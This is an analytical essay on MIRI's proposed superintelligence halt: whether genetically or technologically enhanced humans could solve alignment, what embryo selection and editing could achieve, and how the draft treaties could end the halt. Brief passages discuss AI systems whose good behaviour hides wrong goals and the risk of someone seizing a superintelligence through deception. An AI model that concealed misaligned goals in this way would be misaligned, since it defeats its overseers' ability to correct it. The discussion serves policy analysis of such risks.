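MIRI cites contraception as an example of how far people have drifted from evolution's target, and Yudkowsky told Patel that they drift further as they become smarter and their circumstances become stranger. This raises the question of whether making people smarter on purpose would make them drift further. One online critic thought that anyone alarmed by smarter-than-human machines should be equally alarmed by people with IQs above 300 who still had ordinary human drives for status.

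MIRI's case partly survives the comparison. People have drifted from evolution's target, but MIRI wants to preserve the care people already have for one another rather than that target. If developers could inspect an AI and know that it already had such care, they would worry much less about training it further. MIRI fears that an AI's good behaviour was never connected to good motives.

Still, human kindness evolved among people of broadly similar ability who needed one another, and nobody knows how it would hold up in someone who needed others much less. Yudkowsky warned Patel that breeding people to be nicer than any human has ever been would also change their other traits and take them outside the range that human psychology is adapted to. The same warning applies to making people smarter.

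MIRI therefore needs the increase to be small, and "one or two steps" beyond Einstein is a reasonable limit. People of Einstein's ability have lived among everyone else with recognisably human motives, so going slightly further is a modest extrapolation. But the evidence on judgement suggests that a small increase might not be enough to produce researchers who know when they are wrong. A larger increase is more likely to produce them, but it also makes their motives harder to infer from the people who have lived so far. MIRI's plan works only if some level of ability is high enough to give researchers that judgement and low enough for their motives to be inferred.

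### The risk of a power grab

Enhanced people could keep ordinary human motives and still be dangerous, because those motives include ambition. MIRI calls it "entirely reasonable" to worry that they would seize power, but it expects the problem to be manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic and charitable from the start, their intelligence increases only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

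The first condition works for adults, whose past others can examine, but not for people enhanced before birth, because an embryo has no record of charity. An institution could choose among them once they had grown up, but those it turned down would be just as clever and outside its control. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the sequel by the same supporter, assumes that everyone would have access to enhancement, since restricting it to good people would be largely impractical and ethically difficult. MIRI's conditions could therefore govern the team that works on alignment, but probably not everyone with the same abilities.

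MIRI discounts visible altruism as evidence about AI systems. It is better evidence about a person than about a neural network, but it is weaker when the person could gain control of a superintelligence through deception.

Slow enhancement would give other people time to notice a change. MIRI rejects the same reassurance about AI, arguing that gradual progress doesn't help if the system had the wrong goals from the start. The two positions are consistent only if enhanced people start with good motives, so going slowly is an extra safeguard and can't replace careful selection.

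Giving most people access to enhancement might protect society better than selecting who gets it. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that a technology which empowers only a few people lets them escape society's rules, but if it empowers nearly everyone, it also helps the majority enforce those rules. Enhanced people also cannot copy themselves as AI systems can, which limits how fast a conspiracy could grow. But an early group might still become a close community that did too little to check its members' mistakes, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that society might trust them too much.

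The institution would have to be strongest at the end, when the researchers said they knew how to build a safe superintelligence. Ordinary officials would then have to decide whether to believe people much cleverer than themselves. MIRI discusses a similar problem in its note on medical AI. It thinks its favourite researchers might be able to run a very dangerous project responsibly, but it does not think a sensible planet would put them in charge on their own word. Enhanced researchers would deserve the same caution. They would need a public record of correct predictions, and probably rival teams able to find their errors, before governments accepted their answer.

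### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

Nielsen's worry that more capable people would discover dangerous technologies sooner applies most obviously to AI. The supporter behind both essays divides AI research into work that depends on huge training runs and speculative work that depends mainly on ideas. Governments can find a data centre, but a person with an ordinary computer can do much of the speculative work. Smarter people would speed up that work most, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons why they might help alignment less:

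- Developers get quick feedback on whether a system has become more capable, while the worst alignment failures may appear only in systems too dangerous to test.
- Many people can work on capability separately and combine their results. In alignment, each researcher first has to understand why earlier approaches cannot work.
- A somewhat smarter person can improve capability, whereas alignment may need extremely able people who are also patient, humble and quick to doubt themselves.

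The essay compares raising only people's IQ to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Von Neumann is an uncomfortable example, since he was one of the most capable people of his century and favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

The supporter's general reply is the reversal test, an argument that Nick Bostrom helped develop. Almost nobody thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so raising it probably helps. The best answer to this, given in the sequel, is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them. The present level might therefore be the safest for now without being ideal in any deeper sense. Slow enhancement would weaken that objection.

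*HIA and X-risk part 1* also argues that aligning a superintelligence on the first try depends more on foresight than building a harmful one does, because people who do not care about the harm can learn from repeated failures. Smarter humans should therefore help alignment more than they help reckless development. And if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI.

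A halt would change the balance in MIRI's favour, because the law would allow most alignment research and forbid much of the work that makes AI more capable. But enhancement would put more strain on the research ban. In the earlier example, a cap on training computation held for 65 years when algorithms became 1.1 times as efficient each year. If enhanced people entered the workforce thirty years into the halt, and leaks and illegal work raised the yearly gain to 1.3 times, the cap would hold for only about 43 years. A halt that relied on these people would therefore need either alignment results within about 13 years of their arrival or tighter rules.

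The method of enhancement also matters, because some research could help AI developers. Bourgon's 2024 account of Soares's proposal included emulating human brains on computers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving between 5% and 95% of that problem would be bad, because AI developers could use the partial results long before anyone had a working emulation. MIRI raises the same worry about research into how the brain encodes thoughts and experiences, which might inspire AI researchers before the biologists had finished. Genetic research seems less likely to help AI developers, since a list of DNA variants associated with higher test scores reveals little about how a brain computes.

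## How far and how fast can human intelligence be raised?

MIRI wants people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann but does not say how big a step is. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, put a number on a similar goal in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average, because he thinks getting through the arrival of advanced AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that today's population could not solve in the few decades available. IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so his target is an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would have. About eight people alive should have an IQ of 190 or more, which is six standard deviations above average. No test measures IQ reliably at these levels, so these figures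 only describe how rare such people would be if the bell curve held that far out. On this scale, the child of an average couple would have to gain 105 points to reach his target.

Benson-Tilsen expects genetic methods to work best. Nobody knows how to design a better brain, but researchers can compare billions of existing people and find out which DNA variants the cleverest tend to carry. They do this with genome-wide association studies, which check variants one at a time against the test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Each variant has a tiny effect, and a polygenic score adds the effects up:

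score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and *w* is the estimated effect of one copy. Someone with two copies of a variant worth 0.1 points, one copy of a variant worth 0.2 and no copies of a third gets 0.4 points from those three. A real score includes thousands more variants. The usual measure of a score's accuracy is *r*², the share of the variation in IQ that it explains. If *r*² is 0.10, the score leaves 90% of the variation unexplained.

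### Choosing the best of several embryos

Parents can already use such scores during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes how a clinic removes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer five to seven days after fertilisation and analyses their DNA, often using the parents' DNA as well. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer to the womb, without any change to its genes.

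The expected gain follows in three steps:

1. Across the whole population, the IQ that a score predicts has a standard deviation of 15 × √*r*². If *r*² is 0.10, that is 4.7 points.
2. Embryos from one couple differ less than strangers do, because only about half of the genetic variation lies within families. Among them the standard deviation is 15 × √(*r*²/2), or 3.4 points.
3. The best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies, on average, *i*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean. For five draws *i* is 1.16, for ten it is 1.54, for a hundred 2.51 and for a thousand 3.24.

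Multiplying these gives

gain ≈ *i*(*n*) × 15 × √(*r*²/2).

With ten embryos and an *r*² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224, or about 5 IQ points over an embryo picked at random. Other combinations give these gains in points:

| Embryos | *r*² = 0.04 | *r*² = 0.10 | *r*² = 0.19 | *r*² = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
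| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from ten to a thousand only doubles the gain, and an IVF cycle rarely yields even ten.

Real couples would gain less, because the formula assumes that the best embryo leads to a birth. If each transfer works half the time and parents try embryos in order of score until one succeeds, the gain from ten embryos at an *r*² of 0.10 falls from 5.2 points to about 3.8. The score may also be less accurate among siblings than among strangers. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances, so part of a score reflects non-biological influences. Siblings share a home, so that part cannot help parents choose between them. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science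 facts for polygenic embryo selection* says the calculation depends on two quantities, one of which is accuracy within families, and concludes that selecting for a continuous trait such as IQ has limited value.

### Estimates from 2014 to 2026

In an early calculation, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the following fifty years, and possibly larger ones over several generations. Gwern Branwen extended their work in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using scores from 2016 and 2017. He estimated that common variants could explain at least a third of the variation in existing test results, which would cap the gain from ten embryos at about 9 points. The last column of the table shows the same limit.

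Scores at the time fell far short of that. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Cell* that choosing among five embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points and choosing among ten by about 3, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Those figures fit a score that explains about 4% of the variation in IQ.

The higher estimates since then come from companies that sell the service. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* reports that Heliospect Genomics claims a gain of more than six points, and Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claims six to nine. In September 2026 a third company, Nucleus Genomics, advertised "14 IQ points", which is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7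 points. Freedom Bunker found both numbers in the company's white paper.

Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variation in underlying ability between siblings, which the formula does convert to a gain of 7.1 points. But the 19% is corrected for the unreliability of the test behind the score, a short set of verbal and numerical questions on which the same person can score quite differently the second time. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, the score explains only 11% or 12% of the variation in actual test results, which would mean a gain of about 5.5 points. The correction is reasonable in principle, because an embryo's genes affect its ability rather than a test result on one particular day. But it also assumes that a few minutes of questions measure general ability, just imprecisely.

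A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog could be right even if selection really does add 7 points on average. If half of all variation in IQ lies between siblings, a score accurate enough to produce that gain would pick the smarter of two embryos about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. A child selected from ten embryos would gain 7 points on average, but individual results would vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points.

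Nobody has checked these predictions against adults who were screened as embryos, because there are none yet. The oldest known screened children are just over five, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*, which estimates that there were a few hundred in 2025. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening in the clinic. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) found only modest differences between the breast-cancer scores of real embryos from the same couple, and warns that such scores work less well among family members.

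These disputes hardly matter when the target is a gain of 105 points. If both parents have an IQ of 160 and their children keep, on average, 60% of that advantage, the children would average 136. The company's best figure would raise this to 143. Embryo selection would help more by making very able people more common. If a million selected children gained 7 points on average, about 130 of them would have an IQ above 160, compared with about 30 in a million other children. The chance that any of the selected children would reach 205 is less than one in 100,000.

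### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

The main limit on ordinary embryo selection is that parents can choose only once per generation. Scientists could remove this limit if they could make eggs and sperm from stem cells. They would fertilise the eggs, score the embryos, take stem cells from the best, make new eggs and sperm from those, and start again. Each round would take months instead of 25 years, and only the last embryo would become a child.

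One round of choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score itself by about 1.1 standard deviations (1.54 × √½). Reaching ten standard deviations would take at least ten rounds, and probably more, because each round reduces the remaining variation. The rounds would also need several founding couples, because repeated breeding within one family would bring together harmful recessive genes. Benson-Tilsen prefers a version without embryos, which selects among cells during meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm. He estimates, very roughly, that it could provide more than ten standard deviations of selection in a few months for $100,000, if someone invents a way to do it in cells that keep growing in a dish.

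The gain in IQ is the selection on the score multiplied by *r*, the correlation between the two. Benson-Tilsen starts from a published score that explains over 12% of the variation and rounds the correlation down to a third. Ten standard deviations of selection would then raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. If the score explained the 19% that Nucleus claims, the gain would be about 65 points. Neither gain would bring the child of an average couple to the target of 205, but on paper repeated selection would bring the children of the couple with IQs of 160 close to it, at about 201.

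Benson-Tilsen considers the genetic part nearly solved. The main obstacle is epigenetic. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks on their DNA that determine which genes an embryo can use, and cells grown and selected in a dish lack the right ones. Nobody fully understands which marks a healthy embryo needs or how to restore them. The start-up Conception, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has backed, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, but City News Service describes that work as being at the frontier of biotechnology and far from commercial use.

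Even if the cells develop normally, a second uncertainty is whether thousands of tiny genetic effects still add up at a score ten standard deviations above average, as the arithmetic assumes. Nobody has ever had such a score. Animal breeding experiments give the assumption some support, since most of the genetic variation they reveal is additive, but they don't show how a human mind would turn out.

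### Editing the embryo's genes

Editing would write the chosen variants in directly, instead of searching for an embryo that happens to carry them. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) models this for diseases. In its model, changing ten variants reduces the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1% and that of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to below 0.6%. Choosing among embryos achieves far less. The paper cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation, which is what the selection formula gives for a score that explains about 12% of the variation.

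Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, though they think editing could one day change it on a large scale. The disease results probably overstate how easy that would be, because they depend on a few rare variants that give strong protection, such as those that keep cholesterol low. No common variant is known to affect intelligence so strongly. A typical trait-associated variant shifts its trait by less than 1% of a standard deviation, which is 0.15 points for IQ. Changing one copy at a site would add at most 0.15 points, and changing both would add at most 0.3. A gain of 105 points would take at least 350 edited sites if both copies were changed at each, or 700 if only one were.

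Gene-editing tools cannot yet do this, and geneticists do not know which sites to edit. Association studies usually identify a stretch of DNA that contains the responsible variant and others inherited with it. If half of the edited variants were not the responsible ones, the gain would halve, and the useless edits could do harm. Visscher and colleagues think it may take about thirty years before anyone can edit tens or hundreds of the variants that cause common diseases.

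They also modelled unintended edits. If each intended edit has a 20% chance of causing a harmful one elsewhere, 500 intended edits would cause about 100 harmful ones. If each of those reduced the child's chances of surviving and having children by 0.1%, the total reduction would be about 10%.

The best recent evidence on safety comes from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, which edited the cholesterol gene *PCSK9* and a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin in donated human embryos. Earlier work had relied on CRISPR/Cas9, which cuts both strands of the DNA, and embryos repair such cuts so badly that they may lose whole chromosomes. Egli's team instead used base editors, which nick one strand and change a single letter. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim et al., 2026) reports no large deletions at the target sites,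 and the two edited chromosomes stayed intact in all 117 cells checked. Embryos injected with the editor as a ready-made protein often developed normally, but none of the 19 that received it as RNA got past the first few divisions.

But seven of nine embryos were mosaics, with some cells edited and others not, so a biopsy of a few cells would not show what the rest contained. Accuracy also depended heavily on the guide molecule that leads the editor to its target. The guide for *PCSK9* caused almost no edits elsewhere, but the one for the haemoglobin genes also changed 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, one of them nearly as often as the intended target. An intelligence project would need hundreds of guides, each of which could cause such errors. Jerabek and colleagues call clinical use premature. Bioethicists at The Hastings Center complained that press coverage nevertheless made editing sound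 safe, based on a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

One result of the experiment favours editing stem cells first and making embryos from them later. The researchers grew stem cells from three of the edited embryos, and the line with the haemoglobin edit had none of the wrong edits that were common in the embryos. Scientists could edit stem cells in stages, read their entire genomes and keep only those without unwanted edits. That would deal with both mosaicism and stray edits, but they would then have to turn the chosen cells into eggs or sperm, which faces the same epigenetic obstacle as repeated selection.

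### Changing adults

An adult would not need twenty-five years to grow up, which is why Yudkowsky first looked to adults in 2023.

Gene editing in adults would mean delivering editors into brain cells and changing many variants in each. Doctors already use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease, but they remove blood-forming cells, edit them and put them back, which nobody can do with a brain. Many of the relevant genes act during development and are inactive in adults, the periods in which a child's brain learns most easily have passed, and some cells would never receive the edits. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. If he is right, a volunteer with an IQ of 160 could reach 190 or even 205, so adult editing might come as close to the target as repeated selection does. But the ceiling is a guess, since no experiment has raised an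 adult's intelligence by editing genes, and Benson-Tilsen labels the summary table of his survey as made-up numbers.

Brain implants would avoid genetics. Paralysed people have used them to move a cursor or produce speech, which restores a lost ability but does not raise intelligence. Benson-Tilsen doubts that linking a brain to a computer would improve creative problem-solving much, because nobody knows how to write software that would do useful work on a brain's signals. He is more hopeful about linking regions of one brain, or the brains of two people. About half of the human brain is long-distance wiring, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between regions matters for thought. Artificial links could also be faster than nerve fibres.

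Current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect would probably take more than a million. Reaching a million would take nearly seven doublings, or about 20 years if the number doubled every three years and about 47 if it doubled every seven. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so implanting a million of them would be disastrous. Nobody can estimate the gain in IQ points, because no one has attempted anything like it.

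### The wait for a working researcher

Children need 20 to 30 years to grow up and learn enough to do original research, whatever method produced them. Adding the time that each method still needs gives a rough schedule:

| Method | Gain on paper | Main obstacle | Wait for the first researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among ten embryos | 3 to 7 points; the top figure is a company claim | Accuracy of the scores | 20 to 30 years |
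| Repeated selection | 50 to 65 points | Epigenetic marks in eggs and sperm | 20 to 30 years after somebody solves this |
| Editing embryos | At most 15 to 30 points per hundred sites | Knowing the right variants; stray edits; mosaicism | 50 to 60 years |
| Editing adults | 30 to 45 points, a guess | Getting editors into the brain | Unknown, but no childhood |
| Brain implants | Unknown | Too few connections, and damage to neurons | 20 to 50 years, if connections multiply as assumed |

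Embryo selection is the only method that could start now, and it offers the smallest gain. Embryo editing might in theory reach the target, but a halt would have to last half a century or more before editing produced its first researcher. The draft agreement's training cap would hold for that long only if its ban on algorithms research worked very well.

MIRI's condition that intelligence should rise slowly could lengthen the wait, because doctors enhancing children would have to see how one group turns out before enhancing the next. Suppose each group gains 30 IQ points over the last and doctors wait until its members are 25. Starting from average intelligence would then take four groups, and the last would reach 25 a hundred years after the first was born. Starting with exceptional parents would save a group or two. Larger steps would be faster but riskier. Enhancing adults would avoid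 the delay, because doctors could see the effects within months and stop if necessary.

### Side effects that grow with the gain

Most variants affect more than one trait, a phenomenon called pleiotropy. Some that protect against one disease raise the risk of another, and geneticists have long worried that variants linked to high ability might also be linked to autism or anorexia. A side effect too weak to notice in ordinary embryo selection could become serious at the scale Benson-Tilsen wants. Suppose a disorder affects 1% of people, and each standard deviation of the intelligence score raises the underlying risk by 0.05 standard deviations. Choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the rate to about 1.15%, a change that only a very large study could detect. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would increase the rate to 3.4%.

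Breeders can reduce such effects by selecting against them at the same time, though this reduces the main gain. Benson-Tilsen expects that parents could also choose genomes that predispose a child to exceptional health and sanity. Selection can reduce only the side effects that somebody has measured. Visscher and colleagues add that an extreme combination of variants might not produce a viable embryo, and that common risk variants may be beneficial at another stage of development.

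A related risk is that selecting for test performance may not produce what MIRI wants, which is researchers who know when they are wrong. Nucleus trained its score on association data from about 500,000 people and tested it against results from a short reasoning test. Performance on the test and good judgement may go together reasonably well among ordinary people, but after ten standard deviations of selection on test performance, there is no guarantee that judgement will have risen with it. MIRI makes the same argument about proxies in AI training. It applies more weakly here, since the result is still a human being, but it is a good reason to measure judgement directly before selecting hard for anything. Benson-Tilsen accepts that IQ is a very imperfect stand-in for problem-solving ability, though he thinks it is good enough.

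### What the law allows

Governments are much more opposed to editing an embryo that will become a child than to selecting among embryos. Many allow embryo testing only to prevent serious disease, but the United States leaves polygenic screening largely unregulated. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. China imprisoned him, and scientists around the world called for a moratorium. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

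In 2025, scientific societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. This would do little to set back MIRI's plan if laboratory research continued, because by Visscher's estimate nobody could make enough edits until about 2055. If the moratorium became permanent, heritable editing would no longer be an option, and MIRI would be asking governments to lift a worldwide ban that many scientists support while keeping the one on superintelligence.

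Some safeguards that scientists propose would rule out MIRI's goal of making people more intelligent than anyone alive. For example, Visscher and colleagues discuss a suggestion to edit only towards combinations of protective variants that some living people already have. That rule could make everyone as healthy as the healthiest person alive, but applied to intelligence, it would forbid going beyond the most intelligent.

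Public opinion is less settled than the law. Surveys that Visscher's team cites found strong opposition to editing for intelligence in most countries, but 64% of respondents in India favoured it. In a survey of 6,800 Americans, about 40% considered heritable editing morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and 17% thought it wrong. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, Alexis Komor, who studies gene editing at the University of California, San Diego, said of the Columbia experiments that "the cat's out of the bag". If a few countries allowed enhancement, others might follow for fear of falling behind. That would give MIRI the enhanced researchers it wants sooner, but with much less control over who they were.

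### Children and what people may ask of them

An embryo cannot consent to an experiment as an adult volunteer can. Parents make many lasting choices for their children without consent, and ordinary conception also produces a new and untested combination of genes. But the objection about consent is stronger for larger changes. Choosing one of ten embryos gives a child a genome that the couple could have had by chance. Hundreds of edits, or ten rounds of selection, would give the child a genome that no couple could have had, and the child would bear the consequences of any mistake. Visscher and colleagues warn that people with radically different psychologies might develop very different values from those of people today, contrary to what MIRI assumes when it claims that humans come "pre-aligned".

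Unequal access could make matters worse. American couples pay $15,000 to $20,000 for an IVF cycle (Martschenko and Trejo, *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'*). Heliospect charges up to $50,000 more to test a hundred embryos. Genetic scores also predict best for people of European ancestry, because most of the data comes from them. In Visscher's model, inequality in disease risk rises when few people have edited genomes and falls below its starting level only once more than half do. Public funding could spread the benefits, but a government that wanted researchers quickly would be tempted to start with the families most likely to produce them.

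A programme to end the halt would also create children for a purpose they might not share, and it would be wrong to force them to work on alignment. If one in fifty chose to, a team of 100 would require 5,000 enhanced children, and the other 4,900 would be free to use their abilities for anything else.

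## Who could end the halt, and might it never end?

If researchers, enhanced or not, one day report that they can build a safe superintelligence, governments would have to change the law. MIRI has drafted that law twice, as the treaty of September 2025 and the agreement of November 2025. The last articles of both cover amendment, review, duration and withdrawal.

Both texts are "of unlimited duration", and neither contains a condition that would end the halt. The closest is a phrase in the preamble about preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", but no article explains which conditions would have to change. Scher and colleagues suggest some in their paper's discussion but not in the agreement itself, so governments that signed it would not have accepted them. In online discussion, one defender of the agreement answered that it creates a governing body able to change the rules,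 but this does not settle what would justify ending the halt.

Such gaps are normal in treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None had criteria for ending the whole treaty, and most dealt only with countries that wanted to leave early. But a ban on biological weapons can last forever without depriving anyone of something they should eventually have. MIRI wants people to build superintelligence one day, so the missing clause matters more in its proposal.

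### How the limits could rise

The September treaty, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives power over the rules to a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten countries elected for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. The November agreement gives that power to a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when both agree. MIRI's May 2026 summary says the council will consist of those two "initially and perhaps ultimately".

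| Decision | Treaty, September 2025 | Agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the training limit | The agency's Director-General proposes it, and a majority of council members voting approves | The agency changes it, unless the United States or China vetoes |
| Exempt one kind of work | The Director-General deems it safe, and two-thirds of the council approves | The Director-General deems it safe, unless the United States or China vetoes |
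| Amend the articles | A third of all member countries agree to consider the change, and then none rejects it | The United States and China agree |

Under the September rules, the council can meet with ten members present, so six votes could raise the training limit for the whole world. Oddly, an exemption for self-driving cars would need ten votes.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the November agreement against short-term pressure to relax it. But it also lets either power block tightening. If better algorithms made the cap too generous, the Director-General could lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved it. If the council deadlocked, the cap would stay where it was while algorithms improved, and the halt could gradually stop working without anyone voting to end it.

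Raising the cap would not make superintelligence legal. Article I of both texts bans it "by any means", and both define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would have that ability, so building one legally would require an amendment. Any member could block the amendment under the September treaty, while two governments could pass it under the November agreement.

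### If researchers said that alignment was solved

If several laboratories told the Director-General in the twentieth year of the halt that they had solved alignment, and asked for permission to build a superintelligence, neither text would give anyone the job of checking their claim. The agency has divisions for tracking chips, controlling research, handling intelligence and reviewing models, but it reviews models to find out whether the limits are too loose. The Director-General could create a new division of scientists to check the claim, but its finding would only be advice, and the drafts set no standard of proof. The council also appoints the Director-General and can recall them, so the person in charge of the check would answer to the governments that had to make the decision.

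Under the September treaty, a cautious first experiment could go ahead as an exemption with ten votes. Building superintelligence itself would require an amendment that no member country rejected within ninety days of the council recommending it. If the treaty had 190 members, about as many as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting even to a sound solution, the chance that none objected would be 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%.

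Under the November agreement, the United States and China would decide for everyone whether to end the halt. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote. The agreement permits Protective Actions, such as sabotage, against work that violates its articles. Once the articles were amended to allow the project, a country that thought the solution was wrong would no longer have legal grounds for stopping it.

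If one of the two powers disagreed, the halt would stay in place. Suppose the scientists convinced China but not the United States. The United States might refuse because the method had a real flaw, because it feared that China would build first, or because it wanted trade concessions. The agreement's dispute procedure could not settle this, since it covers suspected violations and requires the same two powers to agree on the outcome. China could withdraw, start a secret project, or wait for the United States to change its mind.

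A country may withdraw from the agreement if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice and give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it remains open to attack if it works toward superintelligence. The agreement would depend on the departing country's cooperation, but a country that believes it has a safe design has the strongest reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and they mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to keep its weapons programme. They suggest several stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips. Those would stop a reckless country from leaving, but they would also stop a country whose design really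 was safe.

Finke recommends four months' notice instead of twelve, so that members could resume development in time if a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to overtake them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The longer notice period in MIRI's November text is meant to protect everyone against the member that leaves, which fits MIRI's view that losing a race matters less than whether anyone wins it.

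### Lifting the halt too early

After decades of halted development, many people would have a reason to want the halt to end. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any exit condition, whatever its purpose. If the halt had a fixed end date, developers who expected no renewal could spend the last years preparing to restart, and everyone who wanted to influence the decision on renewal would have a date to organise around.

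Requiring two rival powers to agree helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the laboratories' solution is wrong but has a 20% chance of convincing each power at any review. If the two judged independently, it would have a 4% chance of convincing both. With a review every three years, a thirty-year halt would give the laboratories ten attempts, and the chance that at least one convinced both powers would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. If both governments relied on the same experts, each attempt could have almost a 20% chance of convincing both, and the chance over ten reviews would approach 90%.

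A sound solution would also be delayed, but that would be much less dangerous. If it convinced each power 70% of the time, it would convince both at about half the reviews, so the halt would last about three years longer than necessary on average. People could correct a mistaken rejection at the next review but could not correct a mistaken decision to build, so the rules should make it harder to lift the halt than to keep it. These figures are also a reason for governments to refuse to vote again on a rejected method until its supporters have new evidence.

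Both powers could also come under pressure to restart at the same time, for example during a deep recession or after finding signs of a secret project in a third country. Their rivalry would then offer little protection, because both would have the same reason to accept a weak safety case.

### Keeping it too long, or giving governments a monopoly

Some people want a permanent ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Sanders, a US senator, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a "permanent BAN on superintelligence". He defined superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human that could operate independently "beyond our control", so a system that people could control might fall outside his permanent ban.

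Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries more about a ban with an exit than one without. He objected to the Statement on Superintelligence, which would keep its ban until there was both a broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". In an exchange collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said people should never build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who had assumed the exit clause was a compromise meant to please people like Ball.

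Ball explained himself in a debate with Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the statement, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. His argument runs:

1. Nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating. Somebody has to build it, or large parts of it, and study it in confinement.
2. Under a ban, only an authorised group could do this work.
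3. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a worldwide cartel of governments.

Governments already have armies and police. Ball called such a project "the worst possible way to build superintelligence" in his original post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

Tegmark answered that governments should treat AI like medicine and require a company to satisfy independent experts, with no money at stake, that the benefits outweigh the harms. But a drug company shows this by making the drug and giving it to volunteers, so the comparison supports Ball's first step. Mowshowitz does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He would instead ask whether the risk was low enough to accept, which leaves open how anyone would measure that risk.

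MIRI can also dispute the first step by arguing that researchers could gather the evidence Soares wants, such as correct predictions about existing systems, without building anything close to a superintelligence. Ball's authorised builder would be trying to learn whether superintelligence could be safe, whereas MIRI would not let anyone start until researchers understood how to make it safe. This answers the objection for most of the halt but not for its end, when somebody would still have to be the first to build superintelligence. One of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting restrictions is a development project under global monitoring.

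The November agreement would also come close to creating Ball's cartel before then. Its agency could exempt "safety evaluations" and other work from the training cap unless the United States or China vetoed it. Those two could approve very large training runs at their own sites while every other country stayed under the cap. They could not legally build a superintelligence without amending Article I, but they would be far closer to one than anyone else. The September council would make such favouritism harder, since ten countries would have to approve. The council would also be harder to set up, because the United States and China would be giving thirteen other countries the power to outvote them.

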